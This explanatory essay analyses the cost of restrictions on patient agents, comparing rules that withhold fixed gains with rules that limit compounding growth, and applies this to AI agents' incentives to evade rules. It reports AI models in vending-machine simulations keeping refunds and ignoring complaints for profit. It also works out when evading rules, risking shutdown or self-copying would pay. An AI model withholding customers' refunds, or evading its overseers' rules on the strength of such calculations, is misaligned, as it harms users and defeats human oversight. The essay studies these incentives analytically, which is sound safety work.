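# How much a restriction costs a patient agent: fixed gains at every step compared with gains that compound

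## What a restriction costs an agent that looks ahead

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to get as much as it can of something it values, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A restriction is a rule that removes some of the agent's options. Most restrictions leave the agent with less of what it values, and how much less depends partly on the rule and partly on how far ahead the agent looks. For an agent that gives heavy weight to the distant future, one rule can be trivial and another ruinous, even if the two look equally mild on the day they take effect. The difference depends largely on whether a rule withholds a fixed amount at each step or limits growth.

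Suppose an agent runs a small shop under two rules. The first requires it to pay small refunds, which costs the shop $4 a week. The second forbids it to reinvest more than half the shop's profits. The shop starts with $100,000 of capital and earns 10% a year on its capital. If the agent cares only about the coming week, it would pay up to $4 to remove the refund rule and nothing to remove the reinvestment rule, because profit reinvested on Monday earns almost nothing by Sunday.

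Now let the agent care about how much money it has in fifty years. The refunds add up to $10,400. Reinvesting everything would turn the $100,000 into about $11.7 million. If half of each year's profit has to sit in a drawer instead, the agent ends with about $2.2 million, drawer included. The reinvestment rule therefore costs it some $9.5 million, roughly 900 times as much as the refund rule. (The refund money goes into the drawer too in this sum. If the agent could reinvest it, the refund rule would cost more, which is one reason why sorting restrictions into kinds takes some care.)

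The shop is invented, but AI developers run tests much like it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes one in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, including demands for refunds, and is scored on the money it holds at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in a similar simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3, a gap too large for that one refund to explain. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later run in which Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

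The concern for AI safety is that an agent that stands to gain a lot from getting around a rule has a reason to look for a way to do so, and may settle on a nearby plan that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues that designers should never rely on this search failing, because it may find strategies they had not imagined. Many restrictions also withhold things that are useful for almost any purpose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources and open options among the commonly proposed examples. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more cautiously in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether such things become valuable to a system depends on the system and its constraints. Calculating how much value a given agent loses under a given restriction is one way to make that dependence exact.

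### Discounting and the effective horizon

Few agents stop caring about rewards at a fixed point such as fifty years from now, so the usual model has their concern fade gradually. It multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for each step the agent must wait. A reward r that arrives after t steps is therefore worth γᵗr today. The model is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trace it to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937.

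A patient agent is one whose discount factor, γ, is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 10 steps away keeps 90% of its value, one 100 steps away keeps 37%, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. An agent's patience depends as much on the length of a step as on γ. An agent with γ = 0.99 per year is very patient, but one with γ = 0.99 per day values a reward a year away at less than 3% of the same reward now.

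The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so one dollar a step forever is worth the same to the agent as $100 now.

The horizon is a rough guide, because the agent also gives weight to what happens after it. At γ = 0.99, 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that hold all but a chosen share of the weight. If that share is 5%, the same agent's horizon is 299 steps.

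A large enough reward can also be worth waiting for when it lies well beyond an agent's effective horizon. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, gave a simulated agent a repeated choice between 4 points at once and 1,000 points after six steps of a different action. With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the 4 points and collected 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 or above, it waited and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered, probably because its approximate planning could not separate two nearly equal values. An agent with γ = 0.6 has an effective horizon of 2.5 steps, yet it waited six because the later reward was 250 times as large. For the same reason, a loss that keeps growing can matter to an agent well beyond its effective horizon.

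Discounting also keeps the agent's total value finite, provided the rewards have an upper bound (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Rewards that compound without limit have no upper bound, so the total value may not be finite for a patient enough agent.

### When something may stop the agent

Impatience is one reason to discount. Another is that the agent may not be around to collect. Suppose that at each step there is a chance p that something stops the agent for good. It survives t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so a reward t steps away has an expected present value of

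γᵗ × (1 − p)ᵗ × r = [γ(1 − p)]ᵗ × r.

The risk has the same effect as extra impatience, so the agent should plan exactly as if it faced no risk and had the smaller discount factor γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, that factor is 0.9801, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. No value of γ below 1 can bring the horizon back up to 100 steps, which is 1/p. An agent with γ = 0.999 has a horizon of 1,000 steps without the risk, but only about 91 with the same 1% risk.

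Fedus and colleagues show that an agent that discounts by γ and faces no risk of dying assigns each course of action the same value as an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. An observer who sees only an agent's choices may therefore be unable to tell whether it is impatient or expects someone to switch it off.

The formula assumes that the agent knows p. If it doesn't, the distant future can count for much more. Fedus and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sozou, consider an agent whose beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution, with low risks more likely than high ones. The weight on a reward t steps away is then 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average risk per step. With k = 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 9% of its value, compared with less than 0.01% under a known risk of the same average size. The difference arises because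 an agent that has survived 1,000 steps was probably facing a low risk all along.

The formula also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect p. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give the example of someone shutting down a robot, and caution that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate where termination depends on what the agent does. This matters here because breaking a rule is the kind of act that gets an agent stopped. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the chance of continuing, α, vary with the action. Each violation then multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor for that step by α, so the agent loses a share of all later reward rather than a fixed amount.

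### Pricing a restriction

The cost of a restriction is the best value the agent could reach without it, minus the best value it can reach with it. The agent can change its plan in response, so if it loses one supplier, it will turn to the next cheapest, and the restriction costs it only the difference in price. A restriction on something the agent would never have done costs nothing, which is why the shopkeeper who looked only one week ahead did not mind the limit on reinvestment.

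This cost can be zero but never negative, as long as having more options has no cost of its own. Every plan available under the restriction is still available once it is lifted, so the agent can at worst carry on as before. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) relies on the same general point about optimisation, that removing constraints cannot lower the best result. Economists also build this point into their standard model of choice. As Lipman and Pesendorfer state formally in *Temptation* (2011), an agent in that model values a menu at the value of its best item, so adding a worse item does not change the menu's value.

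The result has two known exceptions. One is that people who expect to give in to temptation may prefer a shorter menu. Lipman and Pesendorfer report an experiment by Marco Casari with people whose preference between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one reversed as the dates approached. Of these people, 61.5% chose to bind themselves in advance when it was free, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2. An agent with a constant discount factor and fixed goals does not have this problem, because its later preferences agree with its earlier plans.

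The calculations here treat the agent's surroundings as fixed, so they can overstate the cost of a rule that makes other people trust the agent more. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) points out that extra options can lower a player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If customers know the shop can refuse refunds, some of them will buy elsewhere, and the refund rule may then earn the shop more than $4 a week.

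In practice, an agent usually has to give something up to gain more options. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) argues that resources are "never detrimental" to an agent because they only add to its freedom of action. But in the paper's model, an agent with some stake in leaving a region of its world alone will take resources from there once the gain exceeds the most it could lose by disturbing the region. Similarly, evading a rule is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs the effort, the time and the risk of detection. The cost of a restriction is what the agent would gain by evading it if evasion took no effort or time and was never punished, so the agent would give up at most this much to escape. The calculations below leave out penalties and detection unless stated otherwise.

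### Three yardsticks

A claim that a restriction imposes an "overwhelming" cost on patient agents can mean at least three things. It can refer to the absolute cost, which is the difference in value with and without the restriction. It can refer to the relative cost, which is that difference as a share of the value the agent would have without the restriction. Or it can compare the cost of the restriction with a fixed, one-time cost of evading it, to determine whether evasion would be worthwhile.

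Suppose a shop has stopped growing, and earns $200 a week if it skips small refunds and $196 if it follows a rule that requires them. The absolute cost of the rule is $4 times the effective horizon in weeks. Suppose also that getting around the rule has a one-time cost of $1,000.

| Discount factor per week | Effective horizon | Absolute cost | Relative cost | Cost as a multiple of the $1,000 price |
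|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | $40 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | $400 | 2% | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 weeks | $4,000 | 2% | 4 |

The rule's absolute cost grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, although its relative cost stays small at every level of patience. The last column implies that a sufficiently patient agent will pay any fixed, one-time price to escape even a $4 rule, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that small rules are safe. If evasion instead costs $5 every week, no amount of patience makes it worthwhile.

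It also depends on the price staying the same as the agent's future becomes more valuable, but the loss from being shut down grows with that value. Suppose that evading the rule carries a one-time risk q, at the start, of ending the agent's prospects altogether. Evasion is then worthwhile only if (1 − q) times the value without the restriction exceeds the value with it, so q must be smaller than the relative cost. For the refund rule in the table, that means a risk below 2%, however patient the agent is. For the limit on reinvestment, in the growing shop over fifty years, the agent would gain on average from evasion at any risk up to 81%.

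## Working out the two kinds of loss

The refund rule cost the shop the same $4 every week, while the limit on reinvestment slowed the growth of everything the shop owned. Each kind of loss has its own formula, and the formulas respond very differently to patience. Both assume that the agent values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth exactly twice as much to it. (Many agents get less from each further unit, and a later section takes up how that changes the answer.)

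### A fixed gain at every step

Suppose a restriction withholds a gain g at every step, starting now. To the agent, those gains are worth

S = g + γg + γ²g + γ³g + …

Multiplying both sides by γ moves every term one place along:

γS = γg + γ²g + γ³g + …

Subtracting this line from the one above it cancels everything on the right except the first g. That leaves S(1 − γ) = g, and so

S = g / (1 − γ).

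When the restriction removes a fixed gain at every step, the loss is that gain times the effective horizon. It doubles when the horizon doubles and stays finite for any γ below 1.

### A gain that compounds

Now let the agent's resources start at 1 and grow by a factor G at each step, and let its reward at each step equal the resources it holds. (It enjoys the resources without using them up, which keeps the sum simple. A shopkeeper who spends the profits can't also reinvest them.) After t steps the agent holds Gᵗ, which is worth γᵗGᵗ, or (γG)ᵗ, today. The total is

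1 + γG + (γG)² + (γG)³ + … = 1 / (1 − γG),

by the same subtraction as before, with γG in place of γ.

Growth offsets some of the discounting. With γ = 0.99 and no growth, each reward is worth 1% less today than the one before it. With growth of 0.5% per step, each is worth only about 0.5% less, so the agent gives weight to a much longer stretch of the future.

If a restriction slows growth from G to H, the agent gets 1/(1 − γH) instead, and the restriction costs it

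1/(1 − γG) − 1/(1 − γH) = γ(G − H) / [(1 − γG)(1 − γH)].

The denominator has two factors that shrink as γ rises, while the formula for a fixed gain has only one, so the loss from slower growth rises much faster as the agent becomes more patient. For a small difference in growth and a short horizon, this loss rises roughly with the square of the horizon.

This holds only while γG is below 1. When γG equals 1, every term in the sum is 1, and when γG is above 1, each term is larger than the one before, so the sum has no finite value once γ reaches 1/G. For growth of 0.5% per step, that happens at γ = 0.99502, an effective horizon of 201 steps.

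Investors know this condition from pricing shares. If a share will pay a dividend D next year, dividends grow at a rate g, and the investor discounts at a rate r, the share is worth D/(r − g). *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014) discusses a 1957 paper by David Durand on what happens when g reaches r. With a dividend of $1 and a discount rate of 5%, the share is worth $50 if dividends grow at 3%, $100 at 4% and $1,000 at 4.9%, but the formula gives no finite price at 5%.

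Economists apply the same test to whole countries. Everything an economy will ever produce has a finite value today only if output, adjusted for risk, grows more slowly than the interest rate on a safe loan. *The Risk-free Rate and the Risk-adjusted Growth Rate* measures risk-adjusted growth from French government bonds whose payments followed national growth, and finds that it exceeded the safe rate, which would make the total value infinite.

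Growth is rarely the same at every step, and for an agent with linear value, the average matters. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether resources grow by 2% or shrink by 1%, so average growth is 0.5%. With γ = 0.99, growth of 2% at every step would break the condition (0.99 × 1.02 is above 1), but the expected total is still finite, at 198. Older mathematical results often guaranteed a finite value only if even the fastest growth satisfied the condition. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (Toda, 2023) replaces this with a condition on average growth and shows, for a saving problem, that it is sufficient and almost necessary. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) also includes a growth term in its condition for a finite value when rewards have no upper bound.

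### Two rules side by side

An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. Rule A forbids it from earning a second unit at each step, and rule B forbids it from letting its reward grow by 0.5% per step. Rule A is far harsher at first, since it halves what the agent could otherwise earn from the start, while rule B makes no difference at the first step and a difference of 0.005 at the next.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Cost of A | Cost of B | Relative cost of A | Relative cost of B |
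|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.47 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 98 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 200 | 39,800 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 0.996 | 250 steps | 250 | no finite value | 50% | approaches 100% |

At γ = 0.9, the loss from rule A is about twenty times the loss from rule B. The two losses are equal just above γ = 0.99, and beyond that point B's is larger. Between 0.99 and 0.995, A's loss doubles while B's rises about 400-fold. B's loss rises this much because the factor 1 − γG falls from 0.00505 to 0.000025 as growth cancels almost all of the discounting.

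There is some reason to doubt the 39,800 figure, because half of the value behind it comes from rewards after step 27,700. By then, the agent's resources would have to have grown by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. Any realistic limit on growth removes nearly all of the 39,800. A later section covers these limits.

Discounting is not what drives the difference between the rules. An agent that weighs every step equally, but only up to a fixed end, shows the same pattern:

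| Span, with no discounting | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | about 28,100 |

Here the rules cause equal losses at 253 steps. Resources that grow by 0.5% per step take 139 steps to double, so a limit on growth has little effect over a span much shorter than that.

### Prices and risks the agent would accept

The relative loss from rule A stays at 50%, so patience makes evading the rule more attractive only if evasion means giving up a fixed amount. Under rule B, the relative loss rises with patience, approaching 100% near γ = 0.995.

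Suppose evading either rule carries a one-off penalty of 500. Evading A becomes worthwhile once γ passes 0.998, a horizon of 500 steps, and evading B once γ passes about 0.9935, a horizon of 154 steps. Raising the penalty tenfold, to 5,000, works well as a deterrent for rule A, because the agent's horizon must then exceed 5,000 steps before evasion is worthwhile. For rule B, the threshold rises only from 154 steps to about 194. At 201 steps, the sum of losses under B diverges, so no fixed penalty is high enough to deter the agent.

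A one-time risk of being shut down at the start deters the agent better than a price does. As with the shop, the agent accepts the risk only if it is smaller than the relative cost. Under rule A, it accepts risks below 50% at every level of patience. Under rule B, the limit rises from 4.5% at γ = 0.9 to 99.5% at γ = 0.995. Once the sum diverges, an agent that follows it would accept any risk short of certain shutdown.

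### A 1% chance of being stopped at every step

Unlike the one-time risk just described, a risk that recurs at every step changes the sums, because it acts as extra discounting. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto describe an example from Durand's paper, a game in which a biased coin decides at each toss whether the player collects a payment, each larger than the last, or the game ends. If the coin ends the game with probability r/(1 + r), the expected winnings equal the price of a share with growing dividends for an investor who discounts at rate r. The expected winnings are infinite when the payments grow at least as fast as the chance of still being in the game shrinks.

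For an agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance per step of being stopped, the combined factor is 0.9801. The sum diverges only if growth reaches about 2.03% per step (a factor of 1/0.9801), compared with about 1.01% when there is no risk. Fedus and colleagues show that a discount factor γ corresponds to a constant hazard rate of −ln γ, which is about 1% for γ = 0.99. The risk of being stopped adds about another 1%, so the growth needed is roughly the sum of the two rates.

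The risk also reduces the finite losses, especially the loss from missed growth. For this agent, the loss from rule A falls from 100 to about 50, and the loss from rule B falls from 98 to about 16. With the 1% risk, even an agent that does not discount at all has a combined factor of 0.99, so it loses 98 under rule B, which is the maximum loss from that rule at this level of risk.

That is a strong result, but it assumes the agent cannot reduce the risk. If the agent could spend some of its growing resources on making itself harder to stop, the combined factor would slowly rise, and the sum might diverge.

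### What an infinite sum means

The infinity at γ = 0.996 means only that, if the agent facing rule B got free of the rule, its running total of discounted reward would eventually pass any finite number. Its resources would be finite at every step, with about 147 units after 1,000 steps. The total would pass one million after a little over 7,000 steps, when the resources would have grown more than a quadrillionfold.

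So the infinite loss applies to a model in which growth never stops. In that model, the agent would give up any finite amount to remove the restriction. People don't seem to treat infinities this way. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, yet Eisdorfer and Giaccotto report that people typically offer between $2 and $25 to play. Whether an AI system would choose more as the formula predicts or more as people do is an empirical question.

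An infinite sum also gives no answer in some easy comparisons. The shop's capital grows by 10% a year, or by 5% if the owner may reinvest only half the profits. With γ = 0.96 per year, both sums diverge, so the loss from the restriction is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Yet after fifty years the unrestricted shop has $11.7 million, while the restricted one has $1.1 million of capital plus about $1 million in the drawer.

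*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) argues that standard theory treats all infinitely valuable things as equal because its number system has only one positive infinity. Ord instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes. If ω is the total of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly 2ω.

This method gives sensible answers for an agent that does not discount. Under rule A, the agent gets ω instead of 2ω, so the relative loss is still 50%. Under rule B, it gets ω instead of (1.005^ω − 1)/0.005, which is infinitely larger, so the relative loss is infinitesimally less than 100%. The method works less well when running totals swing back and forth. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … can be positive or negative, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals.

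People often discount future gains to avoid infinite totals. Ord thinks this is a mistake, because a technical difficulty with infinity should not change how anyone ranks finite options.

### Ranking plans that have no finite total

An older approach avoids infinite totals by comparing plans as they go along. Under the overtaking criterion, one plan is at least as good as another if its running total does not end up lagging behind the other's. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, traces this criterion to 1965 papers by Atsumi and von Weizsäcker. Many economists wanted to judge policies without favouring the present generation, because Frank Ramsey had called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The model in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) allows people to value wealth itself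 and puts no limit on their utility, so their lifetime total may not be well defined. The paper therefore uses William Brock's 1970 version of the criterion.

For the growing shop, the criterion ranks the plan with 10% growth above the plan with 5% growth, because the first moves ahead and stays there. An agent that pays 500 to evade rule A breaks even after 500 steps, and one that pays 500 to evade rule B is ahead after 329. If the price is one million, breaking even takes a million steps for rule A and about 1,700 for rule B. Evading either rule eventually yields more than obeying it, so a perfectly patient agent, which doesn't discount, would pay either price.

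The two rules differ more when evasion is risky. If evading rule A carries a 60% chance of ending everything at the start, the evading agent's expected total never catches up with a compliant agent's, since 40% of 2 is less than 1. An agent that evades rule B still moves ahead, on average, after about 1,300 steps, even if the risk is 99%.

The overtaking criterion cannot rank some pairs of plans. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) gives an example in which one plan pays 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while the other pays c and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. If c is 1.5, the first plan is ahead by 0.5 after one step, behind by 1.5 after two, ahead by 0.5 again after three, and the lead keeps alternating forever. One remedy is to average the running difference over time, which gives 1 − c. By that measure, the first plan is better if c is below 1 and worse if c is above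 1.

A cruder method ranks plans by their long-run average reward, which is the total over T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. Both of Jonsson's plans average 1 per step, so they rank equally even if c is a million. Anything that happens in only a finite number of steps, including the one-off loss from evading a rule, has no effect on this average.

For an agent that ranks plans this way, rule A reduces reward by 1 unit per step, so evading it is worthwhile for any fixed loss of reward. The method fails for rule B because, without the rule, the average is about 29 over the first 1,000 steps and keeps rising without limit. Nakamura's results concern streams of reward with an upper bound. For these, if a long-run average exists, the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ approaches that average as γ approaches 1, which is the limit of a perfectly patient agent.

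Jonsson notes that no one can write down an explicit rule that counts all steps equally, responds to an improvement at any single step and compares every pair of reward streams, even if the only rewards are 0 and 1. Overtaking leaves some pairs unranked, and the long-run average is unchanged by one-off gains. Discounting avoids both problems by giving earlier steps more weight than later ones.

When a model has a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards have an upper bound, things are much tidier. Dewanto and Gallagher set out an expansion that goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. As γ approaches 1, the value of any fixed way of acting approaches

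(average reward per step) / (1 − γ) + a constant.

The loss from a restriction therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does for rule A, if the restriction lowers the best average the agent can reach. Otherwise the loss levels off at a constant. Gains cannot compound without limit in a model like this, but if they grow for a long time before reaching the upper bound, they can look unlimited to an agent whose horizon ends earlier.

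Blackwell also proved that, in these finite models, a single way of acting is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Past that point, a more patient agent has more to gain or lose but need not act differently.

### Does patience always make an option worth more?

A more patient agent loses more under both Rule A and Rule B, but this may not hold for restrictions in general. In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) examine the closely related claim that an option is always worth more to a more patient agent. They count one agent as more patient than another if it is willing to wait for a later reward whenever the other is. With constant discount factors, this means a higher γ.

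Their main result supports the intuition if the agent can quit at any time and quitting never leaves it with a loss. The reasoning is fairly simple for a project with one run of gains and one of losses. If the gains come first, both agents collect them and quit, and the patient one values those gains more. If the losses come first, only a patient agent may find the later gains worth waiting for. Either way, the project is worth at least as much to the patient agent. The result also holds when the payoffs are uncertain and when the agent can influence them along the way.

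If the agent cannot quit, the result can reverse. Suppose a one-time cheat brings in 10 now and leads to an inescapable penalty of 12 twenty steps later. With γ = 0.9, the cheat is worth about 8.5. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about −1.8, so the patient agent doesn't cheat. Quah and Strulovici recall an example from Amartya Sen in which quitting is costly, and a more patient agent may stop polluting earlier because the eventual clean-up would only get worse. Patience therefore makes an agent easier to deter when breaking a restriction brings large delayed penalties or does large, lasting damage to trust.

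Patience that varies with circumstances causes trouble too. In another of their examples, a project costs 1 now and 2 in the next period, then either pays 21 or loses 4 in the third, with equal chances. An agent that halves the value of a reward for each period of delay values the project at 0.125 and accepts it. A second agent discounts in the same way, except that it gives the final period twice as much weight if the outcome is bad. It is at least as patient as the first agent in every case, yet it values the project at −0.375 and rejects it, because its extra patience applies only to the loss.

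An agent's persistence also doesn't reliably show how patient it is. Quah and Strulovici describe a task that starts with a dull period, is then profitable for a long time, and finally brings heavy losses, so the agent should quit as soon as the losses begin. During the dull period, the agent can dawdle and earn a little, or hurry and lose a little. A patient agent may hurry to reach the profitable period sooner, and then quit before an impatient agent does.

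Restrictions add a complication that the theorem does not address. As an agent becomes more patient, its values with and without the restriction can both rise while the gap between them narrows. Suppose an agent can take either 4 now or 10 after ten steps, and a rule forbids the shortcut of taking the 4. With γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth only about 1.1, so the agent loses about 2.9 under the rule. With γ above about 0.91, the agent would have waited anyway, so it loses nothing.

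Limits on accumulation tend to have the opposite effect. Quah and Strulovici show that if having more capital makes an agent better off at each moment, a more patient agent will always hold at least as much capital as a less patient one. They prove this for a model with random shocks to growth, without assuming a particular shape for the agent's utility or the returns on its capital. So a cap on capital that an impatient agent never reaches may constrain a patient agent that starts with the same resources.

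## How to tell which kind of restriction it is

The cost of the shop's refund rule depends on what the shop can do with the money, even when the rule's wording stays the same. The earlier figure, an additive loss of $4 a week or $10,400 over fifty years, assumes that the money would otherwise go into a drawer. If the shop could instead invest that $208 a year in capital that earns 10%, the refund rule costs it about $242,000. If the reinvestment rule is also in force, so that half of all profit has to go into the drawer, the refund rule costs about $44,000.

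To classify a restriction, it therefore helps to follow what the agent would gain by evading it and ask five questions in order:

1. Can the agent store the gain? If not, the loss is additive.
2. Can it turn what it has stored into a means of earning more? If not, the gains pile up but don't compound.
3. Does the return outweigh the agent's discounting? If not, the agent does better to use each gain at once.
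4. Does another rule already block reinvestment? If so, the loss is additive for as long as that other rule holds.
5. Does the restriction limit a one-off amount, a flow, a rate of growth or a final size? The answer determines how large a share of the agent's prospects it can lose.

Besides money, an agent can keep information, software, access to accounts and other people's trust, and use them to earn more. It usually can't do this with the reward for a single well-judged reply.

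Suppose an agent saves a gain g at the end of every step and earns a return r on its savings. After T steps, the first gain has grown for T − 1 steps and the last has not grown at all, so the total is

g(1 + r)ᵀ⁻¹ + … + g(1 + r) + g = g((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)/r.

An agent that gains one unit per step, with a compounding return of 1% per step, has about 170 units after 100 steps and about 2.1 million after 1,000. Without the return, it has 100 and 1,000.

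Whether the agent would bother to save depends on its patience. If it values money only when it spends it, a unit spent now is worth 1, and a unit saved for one step is worth γ(1 + r). At a return of 1%, an agent with γ = 0.99 gets 0.9999 from waiting, so it spends each gain immediately and its loss is additive. With γ = 0.995, waiting is worth 1.005. That agent can save for 1,000 steps and end up with something worth about 14,000 to it today, compared with about 200 if it spends as it goes. The same rule is additive for one of these agents and compounding for the other. A 1% chance per step of being stopped would raise the return they need to about 2% and 1.5%. (An agent that benefits from resources just by holding them, as in the earlier sums, has no such threshold. Any positive return adds to its loss.)

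### Amounts, flows and rates of growth

A stored flow and a limit on growth both produce losses that compound, but the limit on growth is far more serious. Over a long period, saving g at every step is worth about as much as a single gift of g/r at the start. For the shop, saving $208 a year at 10% is like adding $2,080 to its starting $100,000. The refund rule therefore never costs the shop more than about 2% of what it would otherwise have, however long it runs. The limit on reinvestment costs it 81% after fifty years and 98% after a hundred.

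A one-time 3% risk of closure would therefore still deter the shop from cheating on refunds, even if it can reinvest every dollar it keeps. This depends on its starting capital, though. If the shop had started with $1,000 instead of $100,000, paying the same refunds would reduce its prospects by up to about 68%, because that money would otherwise have been its main source of capital.

A one-off amount is like a smaller version of the stored flow, since it grows with everything else and stays a fixed share of the total. A limit on final size has no effect until the agent is close to reaching it, and a later section covers such limits.

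### A withheld refund in a simulated business

The refund that Claude Opus 4.6 withheld in the vending machine simulation was for $3.50, according to Claude World, an unofficial site. The site also quotes the model's end-of-year reflection that avoiding refunds "saved hundreds of dollars over the year". If that estimate is right, the savings were a few percent of the model's final balance of $8,017.

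The model could store the money, because its score was its balance at the end of the year. It is less clear whether the model could reinvest it profitably. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a model starts with $500 and one machine. The best model in that comparison, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515, or 31 times its starting money. If $3.50 kept on the first day had grown at the same pace, it would have become about $109. But one machine can hold and sell only so much, so once the model can afford to keep it stocked, another $3.50 adds only $3.50 to the final balance. The gain from withholding refunds probably compounds for the first few weeks and is additive after that.

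The scoring matters near the end of the year. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, so a model lost nothing by spending its last dollars on stock. The newer scoring counts only money, so a model loses whatever it spent on stock that doesn't sell in time. *AutoVend* (2026) also counts stock at cost, but gives the agent 20 machines and $40,000 for 180 days. With that much cash, an agent is less likely to run short of money for stock, so the loss from a withheld refund is more likely to be additive.

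Real businesses can fail the test simply because they have nothing profitable to invest in. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with their own business ideas and run them in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and had to offer easy refunds, and that all 15 lost money. One that sold funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. For a business like that, the best use of a withheld refund is to leave it in the bank. The trial was very short, though, and the best use would change if a business later found a profitable product.

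### Seven rules

The table gives a provisional answer for seven rules that a developer might impose on an AI agent.

| Rule | What would make the gain compound | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Honour refunds | A profitable use for extra cash | Additive in a mature business, compounding in a growing one |
| Keep a polite tone | Rudeness or flattery that brings in money or lasting influence | Additive, and usually small |
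| Stop each task after an hour | Tools, notes or money that carry over to later tasks | Additive if each task starts afresh |
| Spend no more than a set amount | A cap that covers investment | Compounding if it does, otherwise mostly additive |
| Use no more than a set amount of computing power | Computing power that pays for more of itself, or improves the agent | Uncertain |
| Make no copies | Copies that earn enough to pay for further copies | Compounding if hardware is available, otherwise small |
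| Acquire no new skills | Skills that make other skills easier to learn | Uncertain |

The effect of the spending cap depends heavily on its details. Suppose the shop may put no more than $10,000 a year into new capital. It earns $10,000 in the first year, so the cap costs it nothing then. After that, its capital grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. After fifty years the shop has about $1.8 million, counting the money in the drawer, instead of $11.7 million. Although the cap is written as a limit on a flow, it limits growth, and it costs the shop more than the rule that halves reinvestment.

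A cap on what the agent withdraws from the business to spend on its own ends would have a different effect. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, models an economy in which some capital produces more capital and the rest, together with land, produces consumer goods. In this model, a permanent tax on consumption lowers the amount people consume but does not change the growth rate, while a tax on investment lowers the growth rate.

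Rebelo's analysis also suggests a test for the harder cases. Growth can continue indefinitely if people can produce a "core" of capital goods without using, even indirectly, anything in fixed supply, such as land. Taxing capital goods outside this core generally doesn't affect the growth rate. The test for computing power, copies or skills is therefore whether the agent needs them to make more of whatever drives its growth.

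The kind of restriction a quota on computing power imposes depends on how the agent uses that power. An agent that uses it to serve a fixed number of customers loses a fixed amount at each step when the quota binds. An agent that sells its services and rents more computers with the proceeds grows more slowly, unless it runs out of customers first. It may also find a substitute for computing power. In a version of Rebelo's model with both physical capital and skills, a tax on income from production leads people to rely more on skills, which weakens the tax's effect on growth. If people can build skills without any physical capital, the effect disappears. By analogy, a quota on computing power harms an agent less if the agent can keep growing by finding better methods.

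If a copy needs $1,000 of hardware and earns $10 a day after expenses, the return is 1% a day, and an agent that reinvests everything can double the number of copies about every 70 days. But if a quota already fixes the total computing power, ten copies each run at about a tenth of the speed, so a ban on copying takes away little except the convenience of working in parallel. If the quota were lifted, the same ban would take away far more.

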